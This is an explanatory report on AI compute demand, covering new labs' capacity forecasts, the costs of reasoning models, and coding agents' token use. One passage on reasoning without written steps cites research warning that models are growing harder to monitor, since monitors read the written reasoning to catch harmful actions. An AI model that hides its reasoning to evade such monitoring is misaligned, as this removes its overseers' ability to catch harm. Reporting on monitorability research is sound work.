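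A lab that follows published methods can run fewer experiments, because other researchers have already worked out which designs fail. It can also train on the output of stronger models. If it is content to stay behind the leaders, it needs very little computing power. Arcee, a small American developer, trained an open model with about 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active for each token, according to NVIDIA. By the 6ND formula, each token of training text took about one-thirtieth as much computation as it did for Llama 3 405B. But a lab that wants to catch up needs final training runs as large as the leaders', and those keep growing.

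A lab with a new approach can start smaller, because it can test its idea on small models and doesn't need a huge training run until the idea works. But it has no published recipe to rely on, so nearly all its compute goes to experiments, and it can't know in advance how many it will need. FutureSearch expects AMI Labs' first public product in about March 2028, so the company may spend for a long time before it has any income. A new approach can also still be expensive. Ineffable's systems have to generate their own experience, which takes inference, and the company is renting a large cluster early.

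So among new companies, a follower with modest aims needs the least computing power. A lab with a new idea probably needs less at first than a follower trying to reach the frontier, but if the idea works, the difference may disappear because the lab will want to scale it up.

### How much compute they may have in 2028

FutureSearch has forecast how much compute each of the six labs will have on 31 December 2028. It counts only capacity that is switched on and used exclusively by the lab. This excludes time on shared cloud servers, so a lab may use more compute than the forecast shows. FutureSearch has revised the figures several times. The table gives the latest published median for each lab, or two medians where it isn't clear which is newer.

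| Lab | Money raised | Compute suppliers | Median forecast, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion plus Nvidia's stake | Nvidia partnership, Google Cloud | 0.7 GW |
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion, including $5 billion planned | Nvidia partnership, Google Cloud | 0.25 GW |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Google Cloud | 0.21 GW |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | SpaceX, Nebius | 0.12 or 0.2 GW |
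| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Google Cloud | 0.11 GW |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Nebius | 0.03 GW |

For Thinking Machines, the forecast depends mostly on how much of the Nvidia gigawatt is running by the deadline. FutureSearch expects a few hundred megawatts of it by then, with the rest arriving in 2029 or later, plus 0.1 to 0.2 GW from cloud companies. It estimates that a gigawatt site costs $50 to $60 billion to build, more than the $32 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimated for New Carlisle. The lab can't afford either without outside help. The forecast is very uncertain. In August, when the median was 0.74 GW, FutureSearch gave a 10% chance of less than 0.18 GW and a 10% chance of more than 1.83 GW. In the best case, Nvidia backs the financing and the whole gigawatt arrives on time.

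FutureSearch's forecast for Ineffable starts with how much computing power the company can afford. FutureSearch estimates that renting 0.1 GW costs $0.7 to $1 billion a year, so the seed round would pay for about one year. In August, it expected a large second funding round in 2027, and its median forecast for Ineffable was 0.28 GW. By late November, it had cut this to 0.11 GW, citing tighter financing for startups. Ineffable had announced no change of plan, so the cut shows how much these forecasts depend on a guess about future funding.

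SSI has more money. FutureSearch calculates that $2.4 billion a year would pay for 75,000 Vera Rubin chips at $3.61 per chip-hour. At 3.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, they would draw about 0.25 GW. SSI's $8 billion would last a little over three years at that rate. FutureSearch's median for AMI Labs is low because LeCun opposes scaling up language models and the company is small. Even the top of the forecast range for AMI Labs is 0.2 GW.

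FutureSearch expects none of the new labs to have one of the world's five best models before 2031, but it may be underrating them. In August, its median forecast for the release of Reflection's main open model was late January 2027. Reflection released Beam in October, at the very early end of the forecast range. However, Beam is the smaller of the two models Reflection has planned, and one release date is weak evidence about compute in 2028.

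### Could they replace lost growth at the largest labs?

The six medians add up to about 1.5 GW. For comparison, suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 11 GW at the end of 2026, the middle of the outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each, and that people expect this total to grow 2.5 times in 2027. That growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which took OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 to mean about 12 GW, up from 1.9 GW in 2025.

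At 2.5 times, the two companies would reach 27.5 GW by the end of 2027. If they grew only 1.5 times, they would reach 16.5 GW. The gap is 11 GW, which equals about 16 new labs with 0.7 GW each, or 110 labs with 0.1 GW each. In general,

*gap = starting capacity × (expected growth − actual growth)*

and the result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Starting capacity | Expected yearly growth | Actual yearly growth | Gap | Labs of 0.7 GW | Labs of 0.1 GW |
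|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 GW | 2.5× | 1.5× | 11 GW | 16 | 110 |
| 10 GW | 2.5× | 1.5× | 10 GW | 14 | 100 |
| 11 GW | 2.5× | 2× | 5.5 GW | 8 | 55 |
| 11 GW | 2.5× | none | 16.5 GW | 24 | 165 |
| 11 GW | 2.5× for two years | 1.5× for two years | 44 GW | 63 | 440 |

The six labs' 1.5 GW would fill 14% of the gap in the first row. This estimate is generous because the gap is for the end of 2027, and the labs may not have that capacity until a year later. If the slower growth continued, they would fill only about 3% of the gap at the end of 2028. The 1.5 GW is enough to make up for a fall in the large labs' growth from 2.5 times to about 2.36 times.

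The sum of the medians probably underestimates the total, because each forecast has a long upper tail and one or two labs may well end up far above their medians. If all six reached the top of the ranges in FutureSearch's comparison, they would together have 5.6 GW, half the one-year gap, but that would require six unlikely successes at once.

New labs look more important if they only need to keep chip orders from falling. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 GW at the end of 2025, if OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW for its rival is right. Reaching 11 GW means adding 7.7 GW in 2026. If their capacity then grew by half in 2027, they would add 5.5 GW, 2.2 GW less than the year before, so their orders would fall even though their capacity was still growing. If the new labs installed half of their 1.5 GW in 2027, they would make up about a third of the shortfall. A few more labs the size of Thinking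 Machines could make up the rest.

Funding limits how many such labs there can be. Renting 11 GW at FutureSearch's price of $0.7 to $1 billion per 100 megawatts would cost $77 to $110 billion a year. The six labs have raised about $18 billion in total, enough to rent around 2 GW for one year if they spent all of it on compute. Noeri's $110 million would rent 11 to 16 megawatts, so it would take at least 700 labs of its size to fill the 11 GW gap.

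The number of labs that can train a large model will probably still rise. Epoch AI projects 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. On the assumptions used above for Grok 4, a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $55 million, which all six labs could afford. But the projection counts models, not labs, and the largest labs release several each. A hundred extra runs at the threshold would also use only as much compute as twenty runs the size of Grok 4's.

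### Whether their demand would hold up

New labs can affect the market more than their size suggests because they need thousands of the newest chips in one building, connected by fast networks. Few such clusters are available at any time. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection got immediate access to Colossus 2. If OpenAI or Anthropic gave up capacity, new labs would probably rent some of it, which would slow the fall in prices.

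Lower prices would let these companies rent more computing power, but they wouldn't necessarily spend more. If the price halves, a lab with a billion dollars for compute can rent twice as many chips for the same billion dollars. The price elasticity of its demand is about one. The extra rentals would keep chips in use, but they wouldn't replace the revenue that chip makers and data-centre owners had lost.

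New labs are also less dependable customers than the ones they would replace. Reflection's two contracts come to about $7.3 billion, more than it has raised in total, so it needs new investors or substantial sales to keep paying until the end of 2029. If it runs short of money, it can end its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. SpaceX can also take the chips back, and SemiAnalysis regards this kind of exit clause as an advantage for an owner that may want the capacity for its own models. FutureSearch lowered its forecast for Reflection partly because a bigger company might hire away its team. That company would still need chips for the new staff, but it might already own enough. If a lab failed, other companies could take over the servers it had rented.

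The same companies also fund or supply several of these labs. Nvidia has invested in at least four of the six, and in Noeri. Google supplies compute to four of the six, and its parent company, Alphabet, owns shares in Ineffable and Discovery Loop. Nvidia's money comes largely from selling chips to the biggest buyers. If those buyers cut their orders, Nvidia would have less to invest in new labs just when it most needed other customers. Venture capital firms might invest less at the same time, since the success of OpenAI and Anthropic is a large part of the reason to fund other labs.

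How much the new labs would slow down along with the large ones depends on why the large labs slowed. If the large labs earned less than expected, investors would have reason to doubt the new labs too. A shortage of electricity or chips would hold back both groups. A voluntary safety pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would favour the new labs most, because they could hire those companies' researchers, rent their chips and try to catch up, unless a law stopped them as well.

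FutureSearch argues that people who invest in new labs are in effect betting that today's language models will stop improving, because otherwise the leaders would be too far ahead to catch. If that bet is right, money could move from OpenAI and Anthropic to labs such as AMI and Ineffable, and one group would gain as the other lost. That would protect the investors better than it would protect demand for chips. AMI's forecast is 0.03 GW, so it would have to grow more than three hundredfold to fill an 11 GW gap.

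There is little sign yet that investors have stopped funding new labs. FutureSearch cited tighter financing when it cut its forecasts in late November, but on 2 December Discovery Loop announced that investors had offered more than the $1.2 billion it accepted. Such rounds show that famous founders can still raise a first billion dollars. But Thinking Machines needs tens of billions for its gigawatt of computing capacity, and its attempt to raise a very large round at a valuation of about $50 billion had stalled by early 2026, after several co-founders left.

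## Reasoning models: more computation per answer

Demand for chips grows when new labs start buying them, and also when the same users get longer answers. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, usually in written steps that the user sees only in part. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) credits o1 with showing that results improve steadily with more compute, both during training and while the model answers.

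### Training on the model's own attempts

During reinforcement learning, a model has to keep generating new attempts because each update changes the model and makes its earlier attempts out of date.

An invented example shows where the computation goes in one training step. A lab takes a model with 32 billion active parameters, gives it 512 problems and has it write 16 attempts at each. If the attempts average 8,000 tokens, that makes about 65.5 million tokens. A program then scores the attempts, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the score that counts is relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

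*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Finally, the training software adjusts the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and copies the new parameters to the chips that generate the attempts. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero, and the lab has paid for 128,000 tokens that don't improve the model.

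Writing takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and the update takes about 6. In the example, writing needs 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the update needs 1.3 × 10¹⁹, so writing is about a quarter of the arithmetic, but it still takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that writing took about 70% of each step in tests with three kinds of task, and the update took 21% to 23%. If the same chips did both jobs, they performed about a tenth as many operations per second while writing as during the update.

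This share grows as the attempts get longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model when attempts could run to 16,000 tokens, and above 95% when they could run to 32,000 or more. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on shorter answers like those customers get, and 58% on longer ones. Most of these numbers come from researchers who were presenting a way to speed up the writing, so they had a reason to test workloads where it was slow. Even at the lowest figure, writing is the largest part of the step.

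Much of that time is wasted. In the *RollPacker* tests, three-quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000, and every chip had to wait for the last answer to finish. *History Rhymes* gives an example in which the first chip to finish stood idle for 76% of the writing phase. Better scheduling recovers some of the lost time. In one test, *TAILROLL* (2026) cut the writing time from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds per step and shortened the whole step by 22%. A lab that is short of chips will probably use the time it saves for more attempts.

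Reinforcement learning's share of a model's total training computation is less clear. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning stage typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, according to The Decoder. That is 0.3% to 3% of the computation used to train Llama 3 405B. The amount was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, fast enough to reach the total training compute of leading models in 2026. Epoch AI expected growth to slow to about fourfold a year after that.

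The largest labs don't publish how they split computing power between reinforcement learning and ordinary training, so outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning has caught up. If it has, the tenfold jumps were a one-off, and its demand for computing power now grows no faster than that of training as a whole. It would still take up more chips than its share of the FLOP would suggest. At the speeds in the *RollPacker* tests, each FLOP of reinforcement learning occupies chips for more than three times as long as a FLOP of ordinary training.

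### What a long answer costs

The same rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter applies when customers use the model, so with 32 billion active parameters, each token takes 64 billion FLOP. A 500-token answer takes 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP, and a 20,000-token answer takes 1.28 × 10¹⁵, or 40 times as much. Attention adds some further computation to the longer answer.

The difference in chip time is even larger, because each answer's KV cache grows as the model writes, so long outputs strain memory more than arithmetic.

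Suppose the model runs on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the parameters fill 32 gigabytes and leave 48 for the caches. If the cache takes 130 kilobytes per token and each request begins with 2,000 tokens of input, the chip has room for about 164 short answers at a time, or about 31 long ones. In both cases, it has to read its whole memory to add one token to every answer, which takes about 80 milliseconds at 30% of the H100's peak memory speed. The chip therefore writes around 2,100 tokens per second when the answers are short and 390 when they are long. With long answers, its arithmetic units do little more than 1% of the work they could.

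Including the time to read the input, the short answer takes about a third of a second of chip time and the long one 52 seconds. The long answer has 40 times as many tokens but takes about 150 times as much chip time. At $2 an hour, the short answer costs a fiftieth of a cent and the long one 3 cents. Real services spread a model over many chips and compress the cache, so the gap is usually smaller, but cost still grows faster than the number of tokens.

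A service can also run several attempts in parallel and return the most common answer. Eight attempts of 20,000 tokens take eight times as much arithmetic as one. They put less load on memory than a single attempt of 160,000 tokens, because each cache stays short and the attempts can share the stored input.

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt at each. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Sixty-four attempts is six doublings of compute, so each doubling added about 1.5 percentage points on average. OpenAI's charts also showed that when o1 reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the compute was multiplied by the same factor. The size of the gain depends on the test. A model that already solves nearly every problem has little room to improve,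 and some problems remain unsolved however long it reasons.

Developers now let customers choose how much reasoning effort to pay for. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at the maximum. Changing this setting can therefore roughly quadruple spending, even with the same users and questions.

### How long answers have become

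Harder tests lead to longer answers, so the table compares token counts only between models that took the same test. The first two comparisons come from a talk Artificial Analysis gave at a 2025 conference, a recording of which AI Engineer published. The third uses Epoch AI's data on a set of university-level mathematics problems, as reported in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). The last comes from Artificial Analysis's tests of September 2026.

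| Models compared on the same test | Output tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (not a reasoning model) and o4-mini at high effort | 7 million and 72 million | 10 times as many |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 million and 130 million | 19 times as many |
| o4-mini at high effort (April 2025) and GPT-5.2 at low effort (December 2025), both scoring 27% | 43 million and 5 million | about one-ninth |
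| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort with the same score | 78,000 and 27,000 per task | about one-third |

Reasoning models made answers at least ten times longer. Some of the added length was useless. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that reasoning models spent hundreds of tokens on questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", though the number varied widely between models.

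Since then, some developers have sharply cut the number of tokens their models write, while others still let them write many to get the best score. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 260 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort, against a median of 88 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Smaller models aren't always faster. In June 2026 tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed 13.5 minutes per task and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 only 6.4, because Sonnet wrote more.

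Customers have also moved towards reasoning models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that reasoning models accounted for more than half of all tokens by late 2025. Their share of requests was probably lower, since reasoning models generate more tokens per request. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who may use reasoning models more than the general public.

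### The claims of 30 times and 100 times

Two much larger multipliers recur in forecasts of chip demand. Both come from *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, a February 2025 article by Kari Briski of Nvidia. She wrote that long reasoning can take over 100 times the compute of a single pass through a traditional model "for challenging queries". She also wrote that post-training, the work done on a model after its first training stage, could take around 30 times as much compute as that first stage. The second figure covers a whole "ecosystem of derivative models", meaning all the versions other companies and developers make from one original.

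These qualifications are often left out. Deloitte wrote in its predictions for 2026 that post-training "in aggregate" uses 30 times the compute of the original training, and that long reasoning uses more than 100 times the compute of a simple request such as summarising an email. Deloitte cites only Briski's article for both numbers, so it adds no independent evidence. NVIDIA has used both figures to promote its Blackwell Ultra chips.

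The 100-fold figure is reasonable for some questions but far too high as an average. In the example above, the long answer took 40 times the arithmetic of the short one but 150 times the chip time. Across the whole 2025 test suite, whose questions were hard enough to distinguish between the best models, reasoning models wrote 10 to 19 times as many tokens as GPT-4.1. A forecaster who applies the 100-fold figure to every chatbot question will overestimate the need for chips several times over.

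NVIDIA's figure of 30 times is harder to defend. For a single model, Epoch AI's estimate from May 2025 suggests that reinforcement learning used at most a few per cent as much computation as the original training. Even if it now uses as much, the multiplier would be one. Another NVIDIA page makes the milder claim that post-training rivals the original training "in some cases".

A whole family of derivative models could use 30 times the original model's training compute, but this is unlikely. Briski says that popular open models can have hundreds or thousands of derivatives. With 1,000 derivatives, each would have to use an average of 3% of the original training compute. Training Llama 3 405B cost about $54 million, so that would be about $1.6 million per derivative. A few companies may spend that much, but most people who adapt an open model surely don't. Briski's article gives no calculation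 for the 30-times figure.

### Shorter reasoning, and who gets it

If a model can reach the same score with one-ninth of the tokens, as GPT-5.2 did in the table, customers have to ask nine times as many questions, or harder ones, to keep the chips as busy. Shorter attempts would also reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning. Google's September 2025 updates to two of its Gemini 2.5 models also saved tokens, using 24% and 50% fewer output tokens than the versions they replaced, according to test results that Willison quoted.

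But fewer tokens don't always mean less computation. GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but each task cost about 15% more because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of either model. The higher price may reflect a bigger model that needs more computation per token, which would offset much of the saving in computation, or it may reflect a wider profit margin.

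People can also use the improvement to get better answers instead of a lower bill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, while the best models get more expensive to run. The savings would reduce demand for computing power most if people were content with last year's results.

*Routing* also saves computation, by sending easy questions to a model that uses less of it or answering them without long reasoning. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes ChatGPT's Auto mode, which decides for each question whether a short, immediate answer will do. The savings can be large because a few long answers account for most of the tokens. If a tenth of questions use 20,000 tokens each and the rest use 500, the average is 2,450, and that tenth uses more than four-fifths of the total. Halving the share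 of long answers to one in twenty would then cut total tokens by about 40%.

Companies can use the same controls to increase or reduce computation. In early 2026, when Anthropic was short of computing power, it lowered the default effort setting for its model's thinking, and heavy users began to hit their limits much sooner. People therefore received fewer tokens that spring than they wanted. A company with idle chips could raise the default effort, which would put the chips to use but might not bring in more money from customers on a flat monthly fee.

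Models now increasingly solve hard problems without visible working, which could reduce the need for written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report from 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that this is part of the reason AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. These figures appear in a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

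If a model no longer needs 20,000 tokens of working to give a 500-token answer, it uses about one-fortieth of the arithmetic. Even if the model had to be ten times as large to do this, it would save about three-quarters. So for questions that a model can now answer without such working, this trend points to clearly lower demand.

Reasoning without written steps saves less on the tasks that use the most tokens. An agent that works for hours has to read files, write code and react to what happens, and most of that text is the work itself rather than reasoning. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without written steps can presumably solve much harder problems with them, and some customers will pay for those solutions. Developers may also keep paying for written reasoning that the model no longer strictly needs, because monitoring programs often read it to catch the model before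 it does harm.

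## Coding agents

*Coding agents*, programs in which a language model writes and tests software step by step, are among the heaviest users of tokens. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the most widely used. Coding agents use compute mainly for reading text, because the model writes comparatively little.

### Why an agent reads so much

When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the agent program sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the request. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to open the test file. The developer's computer runs the command, and the program adds the command and the file's contents to the conversation. The program then sends the whole conversation again, because the model keeps no information between calls. The model may open another file, change some code or run the test, and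 each step makes the conversation longer. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

If the conversation starts with *c* tokens and each turn adds *a* tokens, the first turn sends *c*, the second *c + a*, and the third *c + 2a*. Over *n* turns, the total is

*input = nc + an(n − 1)/2*

A coding agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 per turn sends the model 3.45 million tokens over 50 turns. Only 118,000 of them are new, so the model receives each one 29 times on average.

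The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. A 100-turn job takes 11.9 million tokens, about three and a half times as many as a 50-turn job. A model can only take in a limited amount of text, so near that limit the program replaces the conversation with a short summary. Developers call this *compaction*. The history then starts growing again from a low level, and from that point total input rises roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

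Real sessions follow this pattern. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex by 43 developers. Each request led to an average of 8.8 calls to the model and 10.8 tool calls. In the median call, the model received about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. Only about a tenth of the sessions were long enough for compaction. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 real software problems and found that they used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code.

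People are also giving agents longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex published by OpenAI, used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

### What caching saves, and what it still needs

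The company running the model keeps the KV cache from the previous turn, so prefill covers only the new text. Without the cache, the chips would process all 3.45 million tokens in the example from scratch.

Customers get most of the saving. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens of ordinary input to its Opus models, $6.25 for text written to the cache, and $0.50 for text read from it. At those prices, the input for the 50 turns would cost $17.25 without caching. With caching, the new tokens would cost $0.74 and the repeated ones $1.67, about $2.40 in total, or 86% less. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar saving of 88.6% at a company whose average request contained about 480,000 tokens.

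The repeated text is the largest part of the bill, even at a tenth of the normal price. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, it made up 59.5% of the cost at list prices. New input made up 29.2% and output 11.2%.

Caching saves the chips from recomputing repeated text during prefill, but they must still hold the cached data in memory and read it during decode. At 130 kilobytes per token, the figure used for reasoning models above, a history of 118,000 tokens takes up about 15 gigabytes. The H100 in that example had room for 164 short chat answers at a time, but would have room for only three of these agents. Some models compress their caches much more. The same history would take about 4 gigabytes in Kimi K2.6, by Epoch AI's figures.

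The cache takes up storage even while the agent waits for a test to finish or for a person to type. Zhu and colleagues calculated that if a provider deleted each cache after one idle minute, about 85% of the input would still come from the cache, and idle caches would take up three-quarters as much space as active ones. Keeping them for an hour would raise the cached share to almost 99%, but idle caches would take up five times as much space as active ones. Providers can move idle caches to cheaper storage, but must load them back before the agent can continue.

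Providers seem to start deleting caches after about five minutes. *TokTier* (2026), which analyses the same sessions, found that the cached share of the input fell from 96% after a pause of under a minute to 17% after more than an hour. A developer who returns after a long break and types one sentence can therefore make the chips process the whole history again. Because of such pauses and other gaps in caching, only 19% of the tokens the chips processed as new input were actually new.

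In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) estimated how much electricity this work uses. They followed one engineer's use of Claude Code for ten weeks and counted nearly a billion tokens, 94.8% of which came from the cache. Their method gave about 250 kilowatt-hours, while a common method that counts only output tokens gave about 10. On the higher estimate, the engineer's agents averaged about 150 watts around the clock, roughly a tenth of what an H100 and its share of the computing equipment draw at full load. Nobody has checked either method against metered electricity for such long histories.

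Some of this use comes from the habit of doing several tasks in one session. The engineer's context grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a single task, so most of the history was left over from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for each task would have used about 60% less energy, if everything else had stayed the same.

### Subagents and parallel runs

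An agent can give part of its job to a *subagent*, a second copy of the model with its own conversation. This can reduce the total input, because repeating several short histories takes fewer tokens than repeating one long one. If five subagents take ten turns each and the main agent takes six turns to direct them, the formula gives 1.6 million input tokens, less than half of what one agent needed for 50 turns. In practice the saving is smaller, since subagents often have to read the same files.

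But subagents also remove a limit on use, because they can all work at once. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) reports on one heavy user's 857 sessions over about four months. The user talked directly with the agent in only 59 of them, while 567 were subagent sessions. Simple usage logs can miss most of this work. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only each subagent's last call and so missed about nine-tenths of the subagents' tokens.

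People can also start several agents themselves. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point during one week of June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside the company never ran two at once.

### Agent use inside OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

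Median spending in OpenAI's chart rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the data and found that spending had recently been doubling about every month.

OpenAI valued the tokens at the API prices it charges outside developers, which include a profit margin. If half the price is margin, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's models, the median researcher's tokens cost the company about $300 a day. At $2 an hour per H100, that would pay for about six H100s running around the clock. The cost of a 90th-percentile researcher's tokens would pay for more than 70.

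The two percentiles also give a minimum for the average. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths use at least $600, the average is at least $940. On the same assumptions, every 1,000 researchers would need at least 10,000 H100e, less than 1% of the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The true average could be several times higher, because nobody outside the company knows how much the heaviest users use. Still, these agents probably took up only a small part of OpenAI's compute in August. Seven or eight more doublings from that minimum would take up all of the 2025 fleet, so growth at this rate can't continue much beyond that point.

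Spending may have grown faster than the number of tokens. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison guessed that spending jumped in late July because employees got access to GPT-6 Astra, which costs more per token.

OpenAI's workforce is also a poor guide to other companies. Johnston and colleagues say that employees have no usage limits, know the models unusually well and share their methods. An employee who doesn't pay for tokens can start a run that an outside customer wouldn't think worth $50. The term "researcher" also covers people who build infrastructure or manage projects. And OpenAI sells the product whose use it is measuring, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* pointed out about earlier OpenAI figures.

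The 3.1 workdays measure how long agents ran, not how much they achieved. If OpenAI's agents wait for their tools as much as other people's agents do, the figure also overstates how long the chips were busy. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took up about 60% of the time to complete a request, and the model was writing for about 40%.

### What other companies and developers spend

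Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. At the average list-price cost of Zhu and colleagues' sessions, 73 cents per million tokens, that would have cost $44 million, or about $520 per employee. The median OpenAI researcher used more than that in a day.

Epoch AI estimated from Meta's total that each employee generated about 1 million output tokens a day, assuming 25 input tokens per output token. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded had about 290 input tokens per output token. At that ratio, each Meta employee would have generated only about 80,000 output tokens a day. A demand estimate based on output tokens could therefore be more than ten times too high, although the chips would also do more work per output token because of the longer history.

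Some Apple engineers reportedly had an allowance of up to $300 a day, though their actual spending may have been much lower. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites research by the finance company Ramp, which found that the businesses using AI most heavily spent about $7,500 per employee each month.

The largest individual bill belongs to Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw and now works for OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that his team of three ran about 100 Codex agents for 30 days. The agents reviewed proposed changes, looked for security flaws, wrote fixes and watched for drops in performance. They made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. On average, each agent made a request every 34 seconds, day and night.

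Without the faster, more expensive mode Steinberger used, the bill would have been about $300,000, or 50 cents per million tokens. That was the list price for cached input to GPT-5.5, the main model he used, so nearly all the tokens must have been repeated history. OpenAI paid the bill as a research expense, so the case shows how much three people can use with no spending limit, but it is weak evidence of what a customer would pay.

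The table converts these figures to a common basis, assuming 21 working days a month.

| Case | What the figure measures | Dollars per person per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Average for all employees, at estimated list prices | about 25 |
| Uber | Limit per employee for each coding tool | about 70 |
| Apple | Limit for some engineers | 300, reportedly 200 since October |
| Businesses using AI most heavily | Average spending on AI per employee | about 360 |
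| OpenAI | Median researcher | over 600 |
| OpenAI | 90th-percentile researcher | over 7,000 |
| Steinberger's team | Average for three people | about 20,700, or 4,800 without the faster mode |

### What limits use

Agents often have to wait for people. Zhu and colleagues found that waiting for the user took up 64% of session time, even when they capped each pause at an hour. People also have to correct the work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A company can add agents much faster than it can add people able to check their work.

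Using more tokens also doesn't reliably produce more finished work. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits, which are saved changes to the code. The extra tokens weren't necessarily wasted, because commits don't count research, planning or abandoned prototypes, and most engineers in a company survey said they also used agents for such work. But an employer who can see only the bill and the commits has little reason to pay for twice as many tokens.

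Some spending on coding agents goes to failed runs. Bai and colleagues had agents attempt each problem four times and found that the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Beyond a moderate level, spending more didn't improve the success rate. In expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Agents also used more tokens on problems that no model could solve than on those that every model solved, and for Kimi K2 the difference was about 2 million tokens. The study tested models from 2025, and newer ones may give up sooner. Failures increase demand for computing at first because the agent keeps trying, but they can reduce it later if customers stop giving agents that kind of task.

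Employers' budgets became a more visible limit during 2026. Earlier in the year, some technology companies had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a fad known as "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that an engineer paid $500,000 should be using $250,000 worth of tokens (O'Brien, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*, July 2026). Meta and Amazon had leaderboards of the heaviest users, which gave employees a reason to run agents whether or not the work was useful.

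The cost of coding agents soon led several companies to limit their use. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June, Meta and AT&T were also restricting use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. Walmart set limits too, while the software company Databricks still let its engineers spend freely, according to *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流* (张). *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Apple cut the daily allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October, and that AT&T reduced the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending requests to cheaper models.

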